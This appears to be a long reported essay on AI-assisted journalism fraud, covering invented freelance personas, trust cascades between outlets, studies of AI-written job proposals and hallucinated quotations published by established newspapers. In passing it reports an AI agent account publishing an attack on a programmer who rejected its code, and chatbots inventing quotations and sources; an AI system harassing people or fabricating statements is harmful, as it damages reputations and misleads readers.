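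A personal essay is easy to fake to order because the writer is the only source. Business Insider likes a single relatable situation that fits in a headline, such as living in a retirement village at 38. But when the same names published more essays, the details conflicted. "Tim Stevensen" mentioned two daughters and a son in one essay and "sons" four months later. "Nate Giovanni" wrote in December that he had two daughters and a small boy, and in March that he had two sons and a newborn. In another essay, he listed London among the memorable countries he had visited.

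Stevensen's picture of himself with his daughters showed another man, who had published it months earlier with an essay in a British newspaper. "Amarilis J. Yera" said she had bought her house near Houston in 2019, but her picture of it showed a new building in Dallas that was not sold until July 2025. Her picture of the kitchen had already appeared in a Facebook group based in Kenya.

This is good evidence that the lives in the essays were false, but it is much less clear that a chatbot wrote them. The Daily Beast's detection software did not classify the essays as AI text, though that is weak evidence given the two wrong verdicts at Wired. The editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told staff only that she had concerns about the authors' "identity or veracity". Techdirt describes Blanchard as apparently part of a much larger operation, but The Daily Beast reports no link between her and the other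 names except that the same site published them all.

### The fried chicken wars

Dinneen's own encounter with a false reporter is unusual because he found the man and persuaded him to explain his method. Dinneen had posted on X asking for features that were "big, bold, fun, weird", and received about 300 replies. One, from a Joseph Wales, offered a story based on six weeks undercover among London's fried chicken shops. Wales claimed that rival chains planted spies in each other's kitchens and dead flies in each other's food. He said that he had police reports and private WhatsApp messages to prove it, and that a restaurant manager had handed him a warning scrawled on a napkin.

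Dinneen had read so many pitches by then that, he told Tobitt, his brain was dead. He thought the idea was pretty good and wrote back. He began to doubt it only around the third email, partly because of lines such as an offer to go undercover "with extra fries". He also wondered why a man making a threat would put it in writing. Wales claimed to be sitting in Chicken Cottage in Stratford, where the chain has no branch. When Dinneen challenged him, Wales admitted using AI for the pitch but insisted that he would never use it for the article. Dinneen suggested a call and got no reply.

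Dinneen found that the writer's email address contained the Swahili for "I am", and an obscure agency on the writer's CV led him to an identically worded CV on a Kenyan jobs site. Wales eventually agreed to talk after Dinneen sent him £20 of his own money. On video he turned out to be Wilson Kaharua, a Kenyan economics graduate living near Nairobi. For years he had written marketing copy for foreign agencies under an English-sounding name. He was paid in cryptocurrency or through a PayPal account he had opened with a forged driving licence.

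He said that "AI replaced us" in 2023, so he paid for a service that alerted him to calls for pitches and used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to answer them. "If you were not smart enough, it would have gone through," he told Dinneen. He maintained that he would have researched the chicken story online as well as he could, perhaps with help from relatives in London. He also sent a link to an essay about his father's damaged Led Zeppelin record. A website about vinyl had published it that day, and he admitted it was "pure fiction".

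Much of this relies on the account of a man who had lied to Dinneen for weeks. One part has some support from the founder of a Chicago marketing agency, who confirmed that Wales had written for the agency for years and said that he had replaced about 600 home-based writers with an AI tool.

### Why a good pitch used to mean something

Editors had a sensible reason to trust a well-aimed pitch. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an action can reveal a quality that nobody can see directly, if the action is harder for people who lack that quality. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Spence's example was education, but the reasoning also applies to pitches.

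Suppose a commission pays 500 dollars and one good pitch in ten succeeds, so a good pitch is worth 50 dollars on average. A reporter who knows the subject can write one in an hour, which costs her, say, 30 dollars of her time. Someone who knows nothing about it needs five hours, or 150 dollars. Only the reporter gains by pitching, so an editor who receives a well-informed pitch can reasonably guess that it came from her. A chatbot cuts the cost to a few cents for both, so both send pitches and the editor can no longer tell them apart. At that price it also pays to try hundreds of editors, because one success in a thousand would still bring in an average of 50 cents a pitch.

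In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert measured this change on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of 30 to 250 dollars. They had a language model grade the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the advertisement. Questions about how well the proposal was tailored to the job counted double, and a proposal copied almost unchanged from another one got no marks for tailoring. They used the site's click records to estimate how long each application had taken.

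Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job (a typical step up the scale) improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. Applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only about a minute and a half, but that was apparently enough to put off people who weren't serious.

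In the last months of the data, from late March 2024, the average proposal scored 7.5 out of 18, up from 5.2, and proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9. But a score one standard deviation higher was now worth only about 15 dollars, and a high score no longer predicted that the job would be finished well. Among users of the tool, the most tailored proposals tended to come from the people who spent the least time on them.

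Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written applications. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers won work 19 percent less often than before ChatGPT, and the least able fifth won work 14 percent more often. These figures come from a model of the market before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed them in a real market.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers on the same site responded when the AI tool arrived in April 2023. It uses more than five million cover letters and measures tailoring by how closely each letter's wording matched the job advertisement. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who tailored their own letters gained less from doing so. Employers relied more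 on the site's reputation scores, which reflect past jobs that newcomers don't have. Overall hiring and job completion did not change noticeably in the following months, which suggests that employers coped.

Chatbots can make it harder or easier to tell experts from novices, depending on which group they help more. In a 2023 experiment, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, asked 343 people to write pitches for jobs or start-up ideas, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant experience guessed which writers were experts. These evaluators made 4 to 9 percent more errors when the writers could use ChatGPT, even though they knew which pitches those were, and they became more willing to pay for independent checks. But they guessed more accurately when the writers came from countries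 where English is not the main language. In that group, ChatGPT helped the experts more than the novices, which widened the gap between them. A knowledgeable reporter in Nairobi whose English is imperfect may therefore be easier to recognise when using a chatbot.

These studies apply only partly to journalism. A programmer's proposal is just a sales note, whereas a story pitch contains an idea, which is part of what the editor is buying. A chatbot can supply a good idea, but the pitch no longer shows that the sender can find the people in the story and get them to talk. Editors do seem to be reacting as the employers did. Dinneen says that bad pitches, including AI ones, push him back towards writers he already knows, which he regrets because "you end up without new voices". A journalist's published clips are the nearest thing to a reputation score, but they are easier to fake than a record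 kept by the site that handles the payments.

### Places an editor can look up

"You can't make up a place," Furedi told Tobitt. He thought Blanchard could get away with an opinion piece, an essay about mental health, or perhaps a Wired feature about life online, but not with a story that requires going somewhere and talking to people there. In the two pitches that editors saw through most clearly, those sent to Furedi and Dinneen, a location gave the fabrication away. Maps and business listings cover nearly every town and chain restaurant, so failing to find one is much stronger evidence of fabrication than failing to find a private person.

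In The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*, the founder of the Manchester local news publication similarly argues that AI could not have produced its investigation into the University of Greater Manchester, because the reporter had to win people's trust and meet them in person. He is also asking readers to subscribe, but his point holds for that kind of reporting. He is less sure that he, as an editor, would spot an invented mining town on the edge of Wigan.

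The search that exposed Gravemont works only if the sender has invented the place. A chatbot connected to the web can easily choose a real one, and naming a real place doesn't show that the writer went there. Goldiee set her false interviews in the Scottish Highlands. Blanchard's article for Index was about Guatemala, and her feature for SFGate was about Disneyland.

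## How published bylines and stolen names create false credentials

An editor who likes a pitch usually looks up the writer as well as the story. Hune-Brown did, and The Tyee (2026) quotes him as saying that Goldiee's clippings "painted the picture of an ambitious young freelancer on the rise". The Canadian credits in her pitch were false, but a search was enough to raise doubts about them. Her British and American clips were more dangerous because The Guardian and Dwell really had published her, and anyone could confirm it.

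### The trust cascade

When one outlet publishes a writer, the next may trust that writer as a result, and this can continue up to publications that think of themselves as careful. This trust cascade usually starts at an outlet that checks little, such as a site that runs many personal essays or guest columns. There the writer gains a byline, an author page and a clip.

The writer then pitches a better-known outlet. The editor there searches for the name, finds the clip and assumes that a colleague elsewhere has dealt with this person, and perhaps checked their quotations. The second editor asks fewer questions than they would ask a stranger. If they publish, the writer has a more impressive clip to show a third editor, who sees two outlets that both seem to have trusted the writer. Honest freelancers build their careers in the same order, so the record doesn't look odd.

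In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the general pattern, which they called an informational cascade. People make a choice one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose but not what they knew. After a few identical choices, it becomes reasonable for the next person to follow the crowd despite their own doubts. Later choices then add no information, so if the first few people were wrong, everyone after them can be wrong too.

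A clip is stronger evidence that a writer is genuine if the outlet that published it screens writers strictly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 unknown writers send good pitches and 100 of the writers are fake. A strict outlet publishes half of the genuine writers and one in twenty of the fake ones, which makes 450 genuine and 5 fake. The chance that a writer with a clip from that outlet is fake is about 1 percent, down from 10 percent among all the writers. A lax outlet also publishes 450 genuine writers but lets through 40 fake ones, so the chance only falls to about 8 percent. An editor who mistakes the lax outlet for a strict one will be far too confident that the writer is genuine.

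Now suppose two more outlets accept anyone who already has a clip from the lax one. All 490 writers end up with three clips, and 8 percent of those writers are still false. If both outlets had made their own strict checks instead, fewer than one in a thousand of the writers who got through would be false. In either case, a fourth editor who searches for a writer's name sees three clips and cannot tell how many of the outlets made their own checks.

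Syndication makes the record look longer still, because a syndicator supplies the same article to many publications and one decision can produce dozens of search results. Goldiee's list of Black Twitter slang ran in dozens of small American newspapers, but that does not mean dozens of editors had approved of her. Some papers do not read what they receive. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a supplement from the syndicator King Features that recommended books that do not exist. Tobitt records the newspaper's admission that the supplement had gone in "without review from our editorial team".

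### Daniel Robson

Policy Options, the online magazine of a Canadian think tank called the Institute for Research on Public Policy, published an article under the name Daniel Robson. His author page described him as "an independent Canadian journalist specializing in extremism, terrorism and crime". It listed related interests, such as community security and the legal side of public safety, but no employer, university or city that an editor could contact to check who he was. An editor could look up only his account on X, which anyone can open under any name. But a biography on a policy magazine's own website looks like something its editors have verified.

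Other Canadian outlets published Robson too. He then tried to become a contributor to Türkiye Today, an English-language news site in Turkey, but an editor there wanted a video call, which Robson refused. The editor also asked Les Perreaux, the editor-in-chief of Policy Options, to vouch for Robson, and Perreaux realised that he couldn't. He says in The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) that his "heart sank" when he heard about the refused call.

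To the Turkish editor, a byline in Policy Options would have looked like good evidence that somebody in Canada knew Robson. In fact, Perreaux had emails and other material from him, much like what the Turkish editor had. The cascade stopped because one editor asked the previous one what he actually knew, which an editor can't learn from reading clips. Chris Arsenault, who teaches journalism at Western University in Ontario, called this "basic journalism" in comments to the news agency. Asking isn't foolproof, since an editor who has exchanged friendly emails with a writer for a year might vouch for them in good faith.

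Perreaux went back through the correspondence, found what he took to be signs of AI, and went public on 24 September 2026. Policy Options (2026) said it removed the article because of concerns about the contributor's identity that "could not be resolved". That wording is careful, because a refused call and an unverifiable biography do not prove that no Daniel Robson exists. Within a week, Kestler-D'Amours (2026) reported in *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona* that several sites had removed Robson's work and thought AI had probably generated his identity.

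Those removals call for the same caution as the clips. The Canadian Press reports that outlets acted after being told that Robson appeared not to be real, so several may have relied on the same warning rather than investigating separately. Removing the articles was still sensible, since none of the outlets could identify their author.

Perreaux thinks "there was a human behind this" who was hiding his identity, and that AI only sped things up. That is compatible with an AI-generated identity, because a person can invent a journalist and have a chatbot write the articles. Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026) describes a writer who communicated only by email but also "rarely phoned" the Canadian publications, which cannot both be strictly true. If Robson phoned even once, somebody was willing to speak as him, as somebody was for Goldiee.

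### The false Caroline Williams

Building a record like Goldiee's takes time, but an impostor can take over someone else's immediately. Whoever wrote for Science as Caroline Williams used the name and clips of an established British science journalist. Her experience would have passed any ordinary check, because an editor who searched for her would have found real articles in genuine publications. But the search could not show whether Williams was the person sending the emails.

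John Travis, the managing news editor at Science, told Columbia Journalism Review that his team had dealt with the writer only by email. "We were conned," he said. The writer's reputation may have been why nobody insisted on a call, though Travis does not say so. At Undark, by contrast, Zeller and his colleagues insisted on speaking to the young woman in Pakistan because they could find nothing she had published. Zeller adds that she has placed stories elsewhere, so the next editor who searches for her may find published work.

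The Science article, about how the heartbeat affects the brain's processing of information, appeared in June 2026 and stayed up for three months. Goldiee's articles had been easier to disprove because people she quoted could say they had never spoken to her. The false Williams had corresponded with sources for the story, and they would presumably have confirmed it if asked. Comparing the article with earlier coverage could have revealed the two quotations taken from other journalists' stories, but there was little else to find. Zeller calls the article accurate, so readers had no obvious reason to complain.

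The impostor was caught because they pitched too many editors in a small field. Over the summer, editors at several science magazines, including Nature's features editor, Brendan Maher, became suspicious of emails from "Williams" and separately told the real Williams. Williams posted screenshots of the messages on LinkedIn with a warning to editors in capital letters, and by mid-September someone at Science had seen the post and made the connection. Undark's editors also received a pitch from the impostor. They didn't spot the fraud and rejected the pitch only because the idea didn't suit them.

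Unlike an invented name, a stolen name therefore has an owner who can object. No real Margaux Blanchard came forward to tell editors that the emails were not hers, but Maher could write to Williams, and Williams could warn the whole field at once.

But Williams also bore much of the damage. She told Zeller that she had no idea how many editors now had her on a mental list of people to avoid. Editors who have read the impostor's emails may hesitate over one from her, and her clips no longer prove that she sent it, because the impostor offered the same clips.

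### Dead links and a generated face

Someone using an invented name can't rely on a real writer's career, so they have to supply other evidence that the writer exists. The Mississippi Free Press columnist sent a résumé, a portrait and an email signature with links to social media accounts. Kevin Edwards, who edits the outlet's opinion section, ran the column on 7 April 2026 under the headline "The gig economy is affecting our communities". He saw nothing unusual in it, and looked again at what the writer had sent only after the invoice came in a different name.

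Every link in the signature was dead or led to an account that didn't exist. Edwards concluded that AI had generated the portrait. He then searched for the writer's name together with a company on the résumé, and found another editor who had had the same exchange but recognized the deception before publishing anything. This was his most useful check, because it led him to someone who had dealt with the writer. He could have done all of these checks before the column ran.

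A row of links at the bottom of an email suggests that the sender is easy to find, and an editor who isn't suspicious has little reason to click them. The links may therefore make a false identity more convincing even if they lead nowhere.

A generated portrait is also harder to trace than a stolen one. "Tim Stevensen", one of the names in Business Insider's clear-out, used a family photograph that another man had already published, so the picture could be traced to its owner. A newly generated face has no owner and no earlier copy for an image search to find, but a stock one can still be found. In November 2023 Futurism reported that the portrait of a Sports Illustrated product reviewer, whose biography said he had spent much of his life outdoors, was for sale on a website of AI-generated headshots. The magazine's publisher blamed an outside supplier. It said the supplier had used pen names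 but had assured it that humans wrote the reviews.

Edwards told readers that he had recently received columns from other false authors, who all appeared to be outside the country. He also said he had withdrawn three pieces due to run because he "noticed similar signs". Tobitt reports no invoice or second editor for those three, so the evidence against them is weaker than against the published column. A genuine beginner who writes awkwardly could have written one of them.

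### The cryptocurrency writers

In September 2026, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) raised questions about four prolific writers on technology and finance who had appeared in Forbes, Entrepreneur, Information Age and The Next Web. Press Gazette asked the publications that had run their work to verify who they were, and none could. Three months earlier, Press Gazette had raised questions about four other writers, who had more than 1,000 published articles between them and had still not come forward by September.

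The clearest example is Sadie Ann Williamson, whose name appears on dozens of articles in outlets including Entrepreneur, IB Times and VentureBeat. She presents herself as a blockchain expert who runs her own firm, Williamson Fintech Consulting, in New Zealand. The firm's address is in a shopping area, Google Maps lists no company of that name, and nobody at the firm answered Press Gazette's repeated messages.

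This evidence is weaker than it may look. A one-person consultancy can easily be missing from Google Maps, and plenty of real people ignore emails from reporters. New Zealand's public register of companies would be a better test, although a sole trader need not be on it. The case is more serious because the publications could not help. An outlet that has paid or edited a writer would normally have at least a phone number, bank details or a colleague who once met them. Hacker Noon and Information Age removed articles after Press Gazette got in touch.

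The list of outlets also shows that the first byline in a cascade can come from a famous publication. Forbes and Entrepreneur have both published many outside contributors, and VentureBeat published Williamson in a section for guest writers. Editors have often checked such contributions more lightly than staff reporting. But a biography that reads "has written for VentureBeat" doesn't show which section the work appeared in, so an editor elsewhere may trust it as much as the outlet's staff reporting.

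According to Waugh, the four have a history of favourable stories about cryptocurrency launches, and some appear to be linked to two cryptocurrency public relations firms, Inbound Junction and Market Across. Case studies on Inbound Junction's website feature two of the writers. Several of the four promoted coins connected with the agency, including Gladius, which collapsed and lost investors' money. If a promoter did invent these writers, investors would have mistaken advertising for an independent journalist's opinion. Waugh has not shown who wrote the articles, and an agency can praise a writer's coverage without having invented the writer.

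The company behind Gladius sold its tokens in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out, so at least some of the promotion was probably written without a chatbot. AI has made it easier to fill an invented writer's portfolio, but people were already using one outlet's name to impress another.

### Buying the outlet

All these writers had to get past an editor somewhere, but a company that owns the outlet can invent the journalists itself. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* (2026) describes a recent example. Brown Brothers Media, run by three Australian brothers, acquired dozens of legitimate news publications and then published thousands of articles under the names of more than 50 invented authors.

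Futurism investigated the company and found that many of its authors had made-up professional credentials. After Futurism asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of profiles and articles, and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". According to GIJN, the company then kept publishing AI-generated stories, some signed by an "editorial team" and others under the names of real people, at a rate too fast for those people to have written them.

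Clickout Media, a marketing agency, did something similar with the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. Tobitt reports that up to 20 staff are believed to have lost their jobs after the agency took over, and that AI writers with false portraits and biographies replaced them. Anyone who remembers The Escapist's human reporters may still trust a clip from the site. No freelancer is known to have used these sites to impress an editor elsewhere, but an editor who only checked that the outlet was real would learn nothing about the writer.

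We News, which covers more than 100 Canadian cities and says it is based in Hong Kong, openly labels its reporters as AI-generated. Its Quebec correspondent, "Geneviève Tremblay", has a face and is credited with several stories a day. The Canadian Press tried to question her and her colleagues by chat but got error messages, and an email to the site's contact address bounced. The agency also found its own reporting among the sources the site had rewritten. Readers can learn that Tremblay is AI-generated by opening her profile, but the label is less help to those who see only her byline in a shared link or a search result.

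### Bylines with a political purpose

A political campaign can gain more from a fake journalist than the fee for an article. Readers discount a government's attacks on its critics, but they have less reason to discount an attack from someone they believe is an independent reporter abroad. Karen Allen, a former reporter who now researches AI, told GIJN that people with malicious intent are using the credibility of journalists to push their own narratives.

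In an October 2026 report, OpenAI traced seven false bylines to Iran. Together they had almost 100 articles, or about 14 each on average. That is more than enough for a search to turn up what looks like a working writer, and a later editor would have had no easy way to know the names were connected.

OpenAI could connect them because it could look at the accounts and the instructions people typed into its chatbot, while an editor receives only a finished article and a name. The instructions were in Persian, which is consistent with the Iranian location but only slightly strengthens the evidence for it, since Persian speakers live in many countries.

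Records like these can tie an article to an account and the account to a place, but they do not by themselves show who employed the users or chose the subjects. An investigator would need evidence from outside the chatbot, such as payments or messages from an official, to establish that a government ordered the articles. OpenAI's records also cover only its own products, so the total could leave out anything the same people wrote by hand or with another company's chatbot.

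There is no public evidence even of this kind for Robson. Türkiye Today presents him as a means of attacking Moroccan dissidents, an inference from the people his articles criticised. That is a reasonable guess about the articles' purpose but weak evidence of who wrote them, because a government, a private enemy of the dissidents or a writer hired by either could have produced them.

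## How invented quotations get into print

A trusted byline may get an editor to open a draft, but the draft still has to look like reporting. In most features, that means quoting someone who lives with the problem and someone qualified to explain it. Goldiee's articles quoted plenty of both. Hune-Brown couldn't find the ordinary people. The experts were real, though some were given the wrong job, and their quotes were roughly what they might have said. In The Local, he called this mixture the "characteristic weirdness" of text from a large language model.

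The mixture makes sense if a chatbot had no interviews to work from and filled each role with likely text. Its training text wouldn't establish what a particular construction worker in Hamilton thinks about paying for a doctor, so the model can give him a typical age and complaint. With a professor's name, the model tends to produce a false quotation that resembles her published arguments. But her job title may appear less often in the training text, so the model may produce one that fits the subject. Juliet Pinto had done research relevant to climate change memes, which sounds like psychology, and Goldiee described her as a professor of psychology. Nobody has the records of how that article was written, so this is only a guess, but it would explain why the name and university were right and the department was wrong.

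Editors tend to judge a quotation by whether it sounds like something the person would say. Joshua King accepted the quotations in the Scottish law article because they were what he expected. His knowledge of the field did not protect him and may have made things worse, since an editor familiar with Elaine Sutherland's views would find her false quotation more believable. Real interviews usually match expectations less neatly, because people wander off the subject, reject the premise or decline to comment.

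The people quoted may also fail to challenge an invented quotation that seems reasonable to them. Sutherland recognised the opinions as her own, and Sally Augustin, one of the experts in the Dwell article, was "fine with that material being out there", though she did not remember an interview. People who often talk to reporters cannot remember every conversation, and they have little reason to complain about a remark that makes them look sensible.

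Invented quotations are a problem even when the advice in them sounds reasonable. Fintan O'Toole, writing about a later case in The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026), compares AI-written journalism to a restaurant meal that the chef bought at a supermarket and reheated. He calls such journalism phoney even when it is accurate, because the journalist doesn't know whether it is. Readers take a quotation from Augustin as a sign that she considered the question. If she never did, no expert gave the advice.

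### The Grind's food issue

The Grind, another Toronto publication, had seen the same pattern a few months before Hune-Brown did. It is a free magazine of local politics and culture, made by volunteers. In spring 2025 its editors invited pitches for a special issue on food and received more than 50. They accepted about 24, including some from writers with no portfolio, for articles of 100 to 1,000 words. In The Grind's *Catching Junk AI Stories*, the editors recall that the drafts arrived on time, which they found "kind of weird".

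One draft was about generational tensions at two immigrant-run restaurants in the suburbs. It quoted the owners and described rooms that smelled of turmeric and cardamom and a stained handwritten notebook by the counter. The writer lived outside Canada, so the editors arranged a call to ask whether the writer had visited the restaurants. The writer claimed to be an "expert researcher" who had also written about places in China without visiting them. The editors could find no trace of either restaurant. The writer promised to email links and contact details, but instead sent an admission that the characters and places were "fictional composites" based on "real themes".

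Some non-fiction writers merge several real people into one composite character, a practice other journalists have long criticised. But a composite requires real people, and this writer offered none. Editors ask for details like the smells and the notebook as proof that a reporter was there, but a chatbot can produce them as easily as it produces a quotation.

The editors, Fernando Arce and Saima Desai, then started checking every draft earlier than usual. They strongly suspected that seven were AI-written, more than a quarter of what they had accepted. Some of their reasons were weak, such as American spelling and frequent em-dashes, which plenty of human writers use. They had stronger evidence when a writer sent an eloquent pitch followed by awkward emails, as some did.

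The best evidence came when the editors asked for the sources' contact details. Some writers stopped replying. Two sent addresses that did not exist and telephone numbers beginning with 555, as fictional numbers do in films. Another supplied a website for a labour organiser's workplace, but the site was marked "under construction" and the man who answered the listed number had never heard of the place. A fourth gave an email address for an expert who appeared nowhere else online. Somebody replied from that address and agreed to a video call, but nobody joined it. Desai told J-Source, in *Toronto indie mag pushes back against ‘AI-generated slop’*, that she now had to "actually assume bad faith" when reading drafts, which she found horrible.

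Whoever answered emails posing as an expert presumably knew that no interview had taken place, which is far better evidence of intent to deceive than anything in the writing. The Grind cancelled the suspect articles, asked writers it already trusted for replacements and delayed printing by a week.

### Quotations that nobody meant to invent

In a follow-up conversation in The Local, Hune-Brown said he found it scarier when an outsider tricks editors into publishing AI-made stories than when outlets choose to publish them. But established journalists have also published AI-made quotations under their own names, apparently without meaning to deceive anyone. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, treats hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation, partly because the software has no intention to mislead. In four cases that came to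 light between February and May 2026, the journalists made their mistakes at different points in their work.

Invented quotations got into print at the technology site Ars Technica through a reporter's notes. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library, had refused a code contribution from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. The account then published an attack on him, and he wrote about it on his blog. Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, wanted exact passages from the blog for an outline. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* includes Edwards's statement that he was in bed with a fever and first tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages word for word.

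The tool refused because the blog post described harassment, according to the fuller version of the statement that Tobitt reproduces. Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and got a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He did not check his notes against the blog before writing the article. The article, published on 13 February, quoted Shambaugh as warning that even inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record", a sentence Shambaugh had never written.

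Shambaugh had a different theory. He notes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that his blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up something plausible. Edwards's account is first-hand, but it is a little kinder to Edwards, since a paraphrase at least starts from what somebody wrote. Another of the false quotations, reprinted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, is about human intent and machine output becoming "harder to trace", which is general enough to fit either explanation. Shambaugh had spoken to several reporters that week, but Ars Technica had not contacted him. The site removed the article the same day, and Edwards lost his job by the end of the month.

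At The New York Times, the AI tool itself seems to have turned a summary into a quotation. On 14 April the newspaper's Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative opposition leader, on politicians who had changed parties. He had supposedly said in March that if "these turncoats" had any integrity they would resign that night and stand in a by-election the next day. The quotation ran on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The editors' note, which Setty (2026) reprints in *Erroneous AI*, calls it a summary of his views "that A.I. rendered as a quotation", which the reporter mistook for his actual words.

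The Times replaced the invented quotation with a passage from a speech Poilievre gave in April, in which he says constituents should be able to petition to throw out a member who switches parties. Both versions are hostile to the defectors, and a reader who follows Canadian politics might find either believable. But the invented one misstates his policy by saying the politicians should resign voluntarily, when he proposed giving voters a new power to remove them.

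Willison (2026) posted a longer extract from the note on his blog, which adds that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats "in that speech", so he may have used the word elsewhere. The note does not include the name of the tool or what the reporter asked it, and the Times had no further comment for Setty.

At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, the AI tool never received the article it was supposed to summarize. The journalist apparently mistook its output for a digest of quotations already in print. The tool had invented some of the experts as well as their words. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two more quotations outside them, and suspended the journalist. The editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the newspaper's rules require journalists to process whatever an AI tool returns. In this case, that could have meant opening an article in the newspaper's own archive.

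The fourth case is the largest, and the hardest to believe was an accident. Peter Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and then run the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. By late 2025 he was the company's fellow in "Journalism and Society" and wrote a newsletter about the profession. Menno van den Bos, writing for NRC, could not verify quotations in 15 of the newsletter's 53 posts (*Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, Desmarais, 2026, gives the same figure). Seven of the people quoted confirmed to NRC that they had not made the statements, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*.

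In his apology, *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch says he summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and wrote from them. He says he put words in people's mouths that he "should have presented" as paraphrases. By this account, the summaries were sound enough, and his mistake was to add quotation marks.

One of the people he misquoted does not accept that. In one post, Vandermeersch had attributed remarks to eight people from a special issue of Columbia Journalism Review about the future of journalism. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by one of the eight, points out that none of the remarks appeared in the issue. Its author also searched elsewhere for the remark attributed to them, something about "immersive knowledge", and found no sign of having said it. This is a strong objection, because nobody can paraphrase a statement that does not exist. Removing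 the quotation marks from that post would still have credited eight people with opinions they had not expressed.

He also admits that he knew some quotations were wrong and did not correct them. He had noticed the problem in two articles late in 2025, Tobitt reports, months before NRC published its findings. Even if the quotations got into the newsletter through an honest mistake, that does not explain why he left in the ones he knew were wrong.

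Edwards and Vandermeersch both knew about hallucinations. Edwards covered AI for a living, and Vandermeersch had repeatedly warned colleagues that language models produce "irresistible quotes". Knowing about the risk is little help when a particular sentence looks right and the deadline is close. An AI summary also mixes the source's words with the model's, and a reader can tell them apart only by checking the source.

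Even people who know the original reporting can miss an error. The American newspaper group McClatchy has an AI tool that rewrites its journalists' stories for different audiences. In April 2026, Setty reports, a Sacramento Bee article made with the tool combined the experiences of different women who had accused a congressman of sexual assault. Reporters on the original story had reviewed the new version without catching the error. McClatchy says that an editor changed a line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

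### Stephen Glass had to do it by hand

Journalists invented people and quotations long before they had chatbots. Stephen Glass, a writer at the American magazine The New Republic, made up all or part of 27 of his 41 articles there. In 1998 he wrote that a software company called Jukt Micronics had hired a teenage hacker who had broken into its systems. A reporter for Forbes's website could find no such company. Glass had created a crude website and a voicemail line for it, and he got his brother to pose as one of its executives on the phone. He also forged interview notes for the magazine's fact-checkers.

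The Grind's contributors backed up their stories in much the same way, with an empty website, false telephone numbers and an invented expert who answered email. But Glass went to that trouble for a prominent magazine where he had a job and a growing reputation, while some of The Grind's articles were only 100 words long. A chatbot can write the article and the expert's emails in minutes, so a fraud that would once have been far too much work for a small fee may now be worth trying.

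A fee too low to pay for real reporting can still pay very well for someone who makes up the interviews. Hune-Brown found that Dwell's rates start at 50 cents a word, which would be 750 dollars for a 1,500-word article. If an honest writer spends two hours arranging and holding each of ten interviews, then ten hours writing, the fee works out to 25 dollars an hour. Someone who has a chatbot invent the interviews and spends an hour tidying the result makes 750 dollars an hour. These hours are hypothetical, but there would still be a gap under quite different assumptions.

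AI has not clearly increased how much one fabricator can publish. Jayson Blair, whom The New York Times exposed in 2003, had problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles he had written in about six months as a national reporter. Goldiee published dozens of articles over more than three years. The greater change is that one person can approach more editors at once, and more people can attempt the fraud. Glass could write a funny scene and knew what his editors liked, but a person with neither ability, working in a second language, can now use AI to produce a competent feature on Scottish law firms.

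The lack of skill makes the fraudster easier to catch, though. Glass relied heavily on invented people and companies, which could not complain to his editor. A chatbot asked for expert comment will often name a real professor who can be reached through her university's website. Sutherland and Pinto could disown their quotations because the articles named them. Blair also attributed false quotations to real people, but a careful fabricator would avoid doing so.

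Earlier fabricators also benefited when the people in their stories stayed silent. Blair described tobacco fields and cattle pastures visible from the porch of the family of Jessica Lynch, an American soldier captured in Iraq. The porch had no such view, and the family noticed but did not complain to the newspaper. Augustin was also untroubled by her appearance in Dwell. Editors who wait for complaints before looking into a writer may therefore wait a long time.

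### Essays, opinions and advice

The easiest articles to fake are those that only the author could dispute, such as first-person essays like Goldiee's in The Guardian and those by Business Insider's false parents. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the German Press Council, the industry's own regulator, censured Business Insider over an AI-generated report about a mother working from home with a toddler, published under a named author's byline. One of Margaux Blanchard's essays for the same brand had a similar subject, though DW does not connect the two.

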